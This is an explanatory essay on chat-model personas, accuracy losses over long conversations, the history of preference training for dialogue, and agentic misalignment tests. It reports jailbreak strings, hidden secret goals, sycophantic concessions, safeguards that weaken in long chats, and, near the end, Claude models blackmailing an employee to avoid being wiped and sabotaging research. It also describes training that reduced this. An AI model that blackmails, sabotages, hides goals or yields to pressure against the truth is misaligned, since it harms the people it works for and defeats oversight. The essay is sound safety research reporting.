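Long reinforcement learning may also make the character account less complete. Developers increasingly reward results, such as working code, and the best way to get them may not resemble anything a person in the pretraining text would do. Studies disagree on how much such training adds to what a model can do. Marks and colleagues cite one in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They expected more post-training to make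 aims that don't belong to any character more likely, but their informal impression was that the account had not become worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Some known behaviour fits the account badly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They attribute inhuman mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the limits of the network, since an author can't write a character who knows more mathematics than the author does. They liken the use of nonsense strings that make a model comply with harmful requests to getting the author drunk.

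Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make the account hard to refute, because any inhuman behaviour can be explained as a badly written character. Errors in writing a character should be haphazard, though, so if a model's mistakes consistently served some aim that the Assistant doesn't have, especially across different characters and outside conversations, that would be strong evidence that the network has its own aims. The coin flip doesn't provide such evidence, because the preference it revealed was the Assistant's own. If the model were instead switching between characters, it would mislead users while the features that are normally active when a character lies stayed inactive. To test the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers could check at intervals during a long training run whether persona vectors from the base model still predict what the model does.

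### Training a character

Developers shape the Assistant's personality on purpose, a practice known as character training. The usual approach, which Lambert describes, is to choose examples of how the model should and shouldn't behave. On the character account, developers should consider both whether each example answer is good and what kind of person would give it. Suppose a company wants its system prompt to stay secret. "I don't know" and "I can't say" both keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and training on it may make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Training a model to deny having emotions could have a similar effect if the network infers that the Assistant has them and is hiding them.

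The Assistant also picks up traits from stories about AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a standard example from discussions of AI takeover. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Developers can therefore add better examples to the training data, such as stories about well-behaved AIs.

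Written constitutions can serve the same purpose. In Constitutional AI, a model used written principles to revise its own answers, and a judge used them to choose between replies. Anthropic's later constitution for Claude also describes the character Claude should have, and Marks and colleagues see it partly as an attempt to create a new type of character for the network to draw on. Claude needs some traits that few people or fictional characters have, such as comfort with having no lasting memory or with being switched off.

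Some evidence suggests that a description can shape how a model writes a character, even without demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When a prompt later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. Responding in German is a much simpler trait than honesty, though, and the prompt named the character.

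A well-written character is also of limited use if the model doesn't stay in it. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant, and they treat keeping a model in character as a separate problem from designing the character. Because of the hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, a developer who tests a new character only with standard questions may miss the misaligned version that appears when a user asks for a Python string.

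## What happens over many turns

Because a chat model receives the whole transcript at every turn, its context includes its own earlier replies. If uₜ is the user's message at turn t and aₜ is the model's reply, the model draws its third reply from

P(a₃ | u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

A chat model predicts each reply from its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so it can treat an early guess as an established fact two turns later.

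*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real use. A user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model introduced a bug by copying a setting from its UMAP code that was wrong for t-SNE. Without the earlier reply in its context, it wrote correct code.

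### The same task in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured how much worse models do when a user gives a request over several turns instead of all at once. They split the complete instructions for 600 tasks into pieces. In one task, Jay can build 20 snowballs in an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over the following turns.

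GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn, it chose the piece that best fitted the conversation and rephrased it to sound natural. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or no pieces were left. The researchers tested 15 models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each task. As a control, they gave the models all the pieces in a single message. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

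| Task | Full instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

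Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into two parts. For the ten scores S on one task, they defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 on its good runs and from 68 to 24 on its bad runs. The models could often still do the tasks, but users could no longer count on them to do so.

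The split is less clear than it looks because four of the six tasks are pass/fail. If a model's success rate on one of these tasks drops from 100% to 60%, its 90th percentile score stays at 100 and its 10th percentile score falls to 0. The measure then counts the whole loss as unreliability, even though the model has become worse at the task in the ordinary sense.

The transcripts suggest that conversations go wrong because models often propose a full solution before they have the necessary information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and build on that attempt instead of starting again. They also give too much weight to the first and last turns. Small risks add up over many turns. If a model has a 10% chance at each turn of making a wrong assumption that it never drops, the chance of at least one in five turns is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

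Simple remedies helped only a little. Making GPT-4o's choice of tokens as predictable as possible reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but over several turns it stayed at around 30. Having the user repeat all earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored with full instructions. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Laban and colleagues add that a system prompt warning of incomplete requests improved performance by about 1%. They advise users to ask a struggling model to collect all the requirements into one message, and then to start a new conversation with that message.

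These conversations are a stress test, not a sample of ordinary use. The simulated user never changes its mind and eventually supplies every detail, and the model is scored on its best attempt, so the researchers think losses are larger when real users make incomplete requests. But many real conversations depend less on earlier turns. In the chat logs that Huang, Choshen and colleagues studied, 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. Translation scores didn't fall in a smaller test by Laban and colleagues, because a model can translate each new passage without revising the earlier ones. The 39% loss therefore applies to tasks in which each new detail changes the whole answer.

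### Newer models

When Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested old and new models on the same kinds of task. When the instruction came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's loss was about 29% smaller than GPT-4o's. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. GPT-4o's loss in the original experiment works out at about 0.28, so its results differed more between the two set-ups than the two OpenAI models' results differed within the newer study.

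Reasoning may help more now than it did in 2025. That year, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much performance over many turns as other models did, possibly because their replies were longer and contained more assumptions. On a newer multi-turn benchmark, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), turning on reasoning raised scores by 7.1 to 14.0 points in all five model families where it was optional. The gains were smallest on tests of whether a model avoids acting too early, a mistake close to the main failure in the snowball problem. Reasoning also improves many single-turn answers, so these gains don't show that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance has closed.

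Replies still get somewhat worse after earlier turns even when the final request contains all the necessary information. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) placed self-contained requests at the end of conversations on related topics. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's reply with the reply that model gave to the request alone. The reply given in conversation won 47.6% of comparisons for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B, where 50% would mean that the conversation made no difference. Another model wrote the earlier replies, so the test measures the effect of a conversation's history in general, not of a model's own mistakes.

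### Removing the model's own replies

To test how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer, Li and colleagues edited finished conversations. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed. On pass/fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations passed after the edit, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. The edit helped most with calls to software tools and made programming results worse, perhaps because an earlier draft of the code was worth keeping.

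They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Part of this is due to chance, since rerunning a conversation can change its outcome even without an edit. In a check on 40 conversations with a single model, editing a reply still raised the score by 0.085 more than an unedited rerun. A reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether it mattered, so deleting the oldest turns isn't enough to solve the problem.

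Researchers still dispute whether the models lack an ability or only fail to use it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to models misreading what the user wants, not to a lack of capability. Results from a training method in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) support this explanation. One copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives the complete request, while another receives the request in pieces and learns to match the teacher. This is much like context distillation, with the complete request in place of the fixed prompt. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance without a stronger teacher, so they must already have had most of the ability.

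### Safeguards and honesty in long conversations

Safety training can also become less dependable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

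OpenAI did not explain the cause. One possibility is that the model gradually drifts away from its usual character, the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that open models did this when simulated users were in emotional distress, which is when these safeguards matter most.

OpenAI promised to strengthen the safeguards and later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two further changes. The company trained the model to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation, so it can respond cautiously to a request that would look ordinary by itself. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes that another model writes about serious risks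 in earlier chats. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. These figures are good evidence of progress, but the company didn't publish the starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. A 95% success rate can't rise by half, so the later tests presumably used harder cases or a different measure.

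Honesty can suffer when a user keeps disagreeing. In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and three co-authors found that challenging a model's answer, for example with "Are you sure?", lowered its performance. A short calculation suggests how one concession could lead to another. Suppose the transcript so far makes it 90% likely that the Assistant is a firm character, who gives up a correct answer 5% of the time, and 10% likely that it is a yielding one, who does so 60% of the time. The chance of a concession is then about 10%. After one concession, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the yielding character to 57%, and the chance of another concession to 36%. Real models needn't follow these numbers, but preference training that favours agreeable replies would also make concessions more likely.

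### Why training favours an early answer

Most preference training scores one reply at a time. If a request is incomplete, a judge comparing a confident full answer with a clarifying question may well prefer the answer, because the benefit of the question only appears later. Supervised data has a similar bias. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) gave the paper by Laban and colleagues an award and pointed to a "dissonant gap" between most training data and the way people use the models.

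Adding conversations to the training data helps. Graf and colleagues continued the instruction tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 10,000 synthetic conversations. This raised its win rate against its own single-turn replies from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered its scores on tests of knowledge and of following precise instructions by about five points each. Adding 20,000 conversations to preference training instead raised the win rate from 35.0% to 44.2% and left those scores almost unchanged.

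### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward itself. Their method scores a reply by how well the conversation goes afterwards. Let h be the conversation so far, m the reply, g the user's goal and f a possible continuation. The reward is

reward(m) = average of R(h, m, f | g) over simulated continuations f

R = task score − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score

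The task score measures the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalises long conversations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The third is a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement. To produce the continuations, another language model plays a user with the goal g. Simulating whole conversations would take a lot of computation, so the researchers stopped after a few turns and found that two gave a good balance. They used the rewards in PPO and to choose preference pairs for DPO.

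In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user doesn't want. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the original model's reply higher, and both replies scored zero on immediate correctness. The conversation-level reward was much higher for the question, because it led to a correct function.

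The table compares the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the same model prompted to ask questions and with a version trained by DPO on newly simulated conversations.

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
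| Documents: interactivity, rated by a model | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task performance improved, but the gains were small in absolute terms. Interactivity rose far more, which is less impressive because the training reward included a similar rating. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked many unnecessary questions. It answered only 72.3% of the clear questions directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o.

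### The trouble with simulated users

Like Laban and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to play the user. Chat models are poorly prepared for this role, because instruction tuning usually trains them only on the Assistant's turns. A chat model playing a user is likely to be more patient, articulate and consistent than a real person. Laban and colleagues say their simulation leaves out several things, including misunderstandings over terms, users who give up in frustration and requests that have no solution. They checked whether the simulation worked as designed and found errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations they inspected, but that check did not cover whether the simulated user resembled a person.

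The problem is more serious in training than in testing, because a model can adapt to the simulator's habits much as it can exploit a reward model's errors. If a simulated user willingly answers every question, little besides the length penalty discourages the model from asking, and it may learn to ask more often than people would like.

Wu and colleagues therefore also tested their model on 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of the three versions over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. Some of the benefit of training evidently carried over to real users, at least for writing, but one participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given it.

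## Why alignment research took up dialogue

Training on human preferences predates chat models. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and video games, then on short pieces of text, and turned to general-purpose assistants in about 2021. The basic method changed little, even though people had to judge very different things.

### Robots and video games

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a suitable formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but one is hard to define in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a crude formula may reward the wrong behaviour.

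They therefore let people define the reward through comparisons. While a program learned to control a simulated robot or play an Atari game, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. Most were contractors who had only a one- or two-sentence description of the task. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the program trained on its scores, as chat models later did in RLHF. With 700 comparisons, the program did nearly as well on the robot tasks as it did when trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

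People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. The comparisons also had to continue throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

### Continuations and summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They argued that people often express complex information about values in language, so learning from human judgements would have to work there too. In the simpler experiments, the model continued excerpts from books, and labellers picked the happiest or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original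 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

Summarisation went less well, despite high scores. After the model was trained on 60,000 choices, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers because the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers liked the first three sentences of the text even better than the model's summaries. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. Labellers could also work quickly if they mainly checked for copying.

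In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues responded by working much more closely with the labellers. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

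Training on these comparisons also improved the summaries. People preferred summaries from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The trained models tended to write longer summaries, which explains part of their success, but people still preferred those from a version with 6.7 billion parameters about 65% of the time after the researchers controlled for length.

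Ziegler and colleagues had already named dialogue as a particularly relevant next step. A summary can be compared with its source, but it is hard to say what a conversation should achieve without involving the person taking part. Long conversations also give a model more chances to encounter situations unlike its training examples, where imitation is least reliable.

### What people judged in conversations

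Askell and colleagues built an interface where people could ask their general assistant for help with any text-based task. The interface showed two replies, and people usually had to pick the more helpful and honest one.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues at Google, 2022) described dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Raters labelled separate qualities of each reply instead of choosing between replies.

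| Quality | What raters had to decide |
|---|---|
| Sensible | Does the reply make sense here, without contradicting anything earlier? |
| Specific | Does it fit this conversation, unlike "Me too", which would fit many? |
| Interesting | Would it catch someone's attention, or is it witty or insightful? |
| Safe | Does it avoid violating any of the written safety objectives? |
| Grounded | Can a known source support its claims about the world? |

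Rating replies on several qualities makes it harder to score well by accident. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% for sensibleness, more than some large dialogue models. Safety labels came from 8,000 conversations in which crowdworkers talked naturally, raised sensitive topics or tried to make the model violate the safety objectives. LaMDA learned to predict the labels, and the software used its predictions to discard unsafe replies and rank the rest.

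Without this extra training, larger versions of LaMDA gave better replies but were hardly any safer. Training on the labels improved both quality and safety. Thoppilan and colleagues described their safety work, at a high level, as a process for aligning AI with human values.

Later that year, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, whose raters compared replies and answered narrower questions. At each turn, they judged whether the possible replies were plausible and supported by the evidence shown with them, then chose the one they preferred. In a separate task, they received one rule, such as not making assumptions about the user, and tried to get Sparrow to break it in a reasonable conversation. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended less ambiguous tasks of this sort, because even honest labellers weigh accuracy,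 grammar and coverage differently when picking a single best answer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its training method was close to InstructGPT's, but anyone could talk to ChatGPT. Alignment researchers already had most of their reasons for working on dialogue by then.

### A setting with room for many failures

People can put almost any request into a conversation, so a general assistant can fail in ways that a summariser can't, such as by giving dangerous instructions, insulting or flattering the user, or claiming abilities it lacks. Askell and colleagues argued that researchers may not see the full range of failures unless they train a general assistant and let people probe it in any way they like. Researchers can also compare techniques more easily in one general setting, and find out when a simple one, such as a prompt, makes expensive human feedback unnecessary.

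They added that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. Most earlier alignment research had studied specialised systems, tested a technique on part of the problem or remained theoretical. Researchers had the excuse that no capable general-purpose system existed to study, until large language models provided one.

The drawback of such a broad setting is that no test covers much of it. Askell and colleagues' main test, for example, covered only a tiny sample of what people might ask.

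### Judgements without an answer key

People can judge many replies without special training because they already know what a rude, evasive or irrelevant answer looks like. Short clips of a video game can be harder to assess. Christiano and colleagues suspected that confusing clips were one reason their program never got past the first level of Qbert when it learned from real people. Conversations are also harder to judge when they depend on facts, so LaMDA's raters had search tools to check them.

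Many requests also have a large number of good answers. Two good explanations of how to throw a ball, for example, may share few words. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure for summaries, counts the overlap with a reference text and often disagrees with human judgements. In Ziegler and colleagues' happiness experiment, labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the scores of an automatic review classifier in 77% of cases. Comparisons are useful because a person can say which of two explanations is better without defining a perfect one. The case for human comparisons is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer.

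### Someone to address

Some behaviours that alignment researchers care about, such as refusing a request or correcting someone's mistake, hardly make sense without a second party. "I don't know" is honest or dishonest only if a particular speaker says it about their own knowledge, and a base model continuing a document has no fixed speaker.

Askell and colleagues give many examples of such behaviour in their description of a good assistant. The assistant should ask for missing details, state its uncertainty without misleading the user, and politely refuse to help build a bomb. If a user asks how to build a website in assembly language, a low-level programming language poorly suited to the task, it should suggest a different approach. A summariser or translator could also report a problem with its input, but it would then be holding a short conversation.

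Dialogue also matters for some proposals to supervise systems that are too capable for people to check unaided. In debate, for example, two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, models help people evaluate the work of other models. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that these methods require people and models to communicate, and saw training language models on human preferences as a step towards them. They did not think language models were ready for these methods in general.

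### One interface and a very large public

Dialogue is also practical for research because the screen on which a person asks for help can show two replies and record which one the person chooses. These choices give researchers both training data and a comparison between models. Askell and colleagues noted that they could use a very similar screen for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Researchers working on a simulated robot would need quite different arrangements for serving customers, collecting feedback and looking for failures.

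The number of people using chat products has since become a reason in itself to study dialogue. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The weekly figure had been 900 million in February. At this scale, a fault that affects one user in 100,000 each week reaches about 12,000 people. Research on dialogue remains urgent because of this scale, but it began for other reasons, since Askell and colleagues made their case a year before ChatGPT existed.

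### How a reply looks and what it does

Raters see a reply but usually not what happens when someone acts on it. The copied summaries were an early sign of this problem, since labellers rewarded a feature that was easy to check. Stiennon and colleagues supervised labellers more closely and brought their judgements into line with the researchers', but the researchers also saw only the text. Ziegler and colleagues warned against evaluating a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good result may only mean that the model has learned the pool's habits.

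Giving people better tools is a partial answer. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This sounds plausible, but Thoppilan and colleagues pointed out that Gascoigne held her first solo shows in the 1970s, after Miró's active years. Before replying, LaMDA ran two searches, found no support for the claim and wrote instead that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement. It had learned to check its drafts from crowdworkers who looked up its claims and rewrote its replies. With this training, known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world, still well below the rate for crowdworkers with the same tools.

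Even a fully sourced reply can lead to a bad outcome, and someone rating legal or medical advice on the day it is given cannot know how it will turn out. CollabLLM rewards a model for the result of a simulated conversation, which covers more than the next reply but nothing that happens after the conversation ends. The objection is therefore strongest for advice with delayed consequences and much weaker for a request to make a paragraph friendlier, where a reader can see most of the effect at once.

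### Preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether preferences are the right target for alignment. It described the dominant approach as "preferentist". This approach assumes that preferences represent human values well enough, that acting rationally means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that an aligned system should satisfy the preferences of one person or of many.

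The basic objection to learning from preference comparisons is that people form preferences from values and reasons, which a choice between two options doesn't reveal. A reward model also gives every reply a number, so it can rank any two, whereas a person may find two careers or two moral duties impossible to compare.

Preferences also change, sometimes because people have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. A system that tries to maximize reward across many tasks could then gain by influencing what people ask for, for instance by persuading a user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if interaction partly creates preferences, a measure of how well a system satisfies them can't distinguish respect for the user from success at shaping what the user wants.

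Combining the judgements of many people creates further difficulties. If most users say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, their answers are weak evidence of whether it should. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements is likely to reproduce it.

The method of combining judgements matters too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF with many labellers is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's place in every voter's ranking. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But if raters compare all the pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%:

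A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7

The reward model will therefore score B highest. B may be a sensible compromise, but the same raters would have chosen A if C had not been an option. A developer who pools the comparisons is using a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also defend existing practice. Paid raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard for how an assistant should behave, even if papers describe them as human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning models with the ideal of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them, respects the values behind their requests and takes other people's interests into account.

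Dialogue looks like a better setting under this defence than under the preferentist view, because helping someone well involves finding out what they want and sometimes disagreeing with them. The defence works for raters who follow written criteria, but not for users' thumbs-up ratings, which do record personal approval. OpenAI partly blamed those ratings for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

It also leaves open who sets the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate it. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most or, in the example of the stories, giving copyright holders a veto. In practice, the company that trains the model usually writes the criteria. Askell and colleagues said they had not answered whom a system should be aligned with or how to combine conflicting interests. They also warned that efficient alignment techniques would work for any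 choice of values, including those of someone who wanted a tool for censorship or oppression.

### Commercial demand

Companies may have studied dialogue because they could sell it. Researchers at AI companies led all of the work described here, from the simulated robots to Sparrow, and Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA in education and content recommendation. The commercial stakes became obvious as soon as ChatGPT was released. Nine days later, Fortune (2022) quoted the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz as saying that losing even 5% of the search market would be a "huge number" for Google.

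Commercial demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ziegler and colleagues argued for work on dialogue in 2019, before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3. They gave reasons based on safety as well as ability, and those reasons would hold even if nobody made money from chatbots. Demand probably had more influence later, on how many researchers worked on chat models and which faults they fixed first. Companies had more commercial reason to fix unhelpful answers than excessive agreement with users, since unhelpful answers quickly drive customers away and excessive agreement may not.

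### What a polite assistant can reveal about stronger systems

Good behaviour in conversation may be weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. A model might answer politely because it has neither the ability nor the opportunity to do anything worse. Stiennon and colleagues observed that the facts a summariser invents are easy to spot and fairly harmless. They expected more powerful systems, given more important tasks, to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

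Askell and colleagues shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems might be a different kind of problem, but they thought the best place to start was "an aligned baseline at current capability levels". If researchers achieved one, they could study how the methods worked as models grew, and have others try to break the result. If they kept failing, they would learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for spending more on alignment and being more cautious about building and releasing larger models.

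The argument is strongest when a method fails, because developers who can't make a weak model honest have little reason to trust the same methods on a strong one. Success is harder to interpret, since a method may work only while people can still recognise a bad answer. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they had not chosen helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with security in mind, and that developers would also need safeguards to limit the damage from a model that isn't fully aligned. They had considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. This matters more as a model becomes harder to supervise.

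A baseline also goes out of date, so researchers have to establish it again for each more capable model. The 2021 baseline concerned models that could only write text. A model that can take actions needs tests of what it does as well as what it says.

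## Whether alignment learned in conversation holds for agents

A chat model becomes an agent when software gives it tools and lets it act on the results without waiting for a person at each step. In some cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models ran this way for 10 to 34 hours. Much of the training meant to make such models helpful, honest and harmless used plain conversations, where a model can only write. That training may not carry over when the model controls an email account or a command line.

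*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) points out that a chat model can cause harm only through its user, who can ignore a bad reply, while an agent can cause harm directly. Refusing is also not a safe default for an agent. If someone asks it to send firefighters to a burning building, refusing may be the most dangerous response.

### The blackmail test

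In 2025, Anthropic published tests for agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes harmful action to protect itself or its goal. In the best-known test, the model handles email for a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it with his superiors' approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Models from other developers also resorted to blackmail. Similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

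Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer account of the same work. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such acts, training for other abilities might have encouraged them, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

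Two results support this. In a smaller version of the post-training that focused on alignment data, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. The training therefore did not cause the misconduct, but it did little to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged cancer research less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Under another name, the model may be writing an AI from a story instead of the Assistant, as the persona selection model would predict.

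The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. A training run focused on alignment data can't show much about the effects of long reinforcement learning on programming or other tasks, and Anthropic later found that this kind of reinforcement learning can cause serious misconduct.

### Near-copies of the test

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the harmful option. Average misconduct on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

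They then improved the answers by generating them with a system prompt that encouraged the model to think about its role, admit uncertainty and argue openly against unjust rules without breaking them. They removed the prompt before training, much as in context distillation. The model avoided the harmful option in both sets of transcripts, but it spent more effort explaining its ethical reasons in the new set. Training on the new set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

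Training on highly ethical answers reduced misconduct more when the answers followed a prompt telling the model to be ruthless. This is inoculation prompting in reverse, since the prompt makes an ethical answer more surprising.

### Advice for someone else's dilemma

The most efficient training data consisted of chats in which the user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked for advice. In one chat, a security specialist at a power company wanted to let automated defences affect more of the grid without human approval, because attackers were exploiting the wait for approval. Claude declined to pick a new limit. It asked what had caused an earlier automated power cut, suggested responding immediately only with measures that were easy to reverse, and left the decision to the people responsible for the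 grid.

Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The table shows Sonnet 4's average misconduct on the three tests.

| Added training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, without added ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
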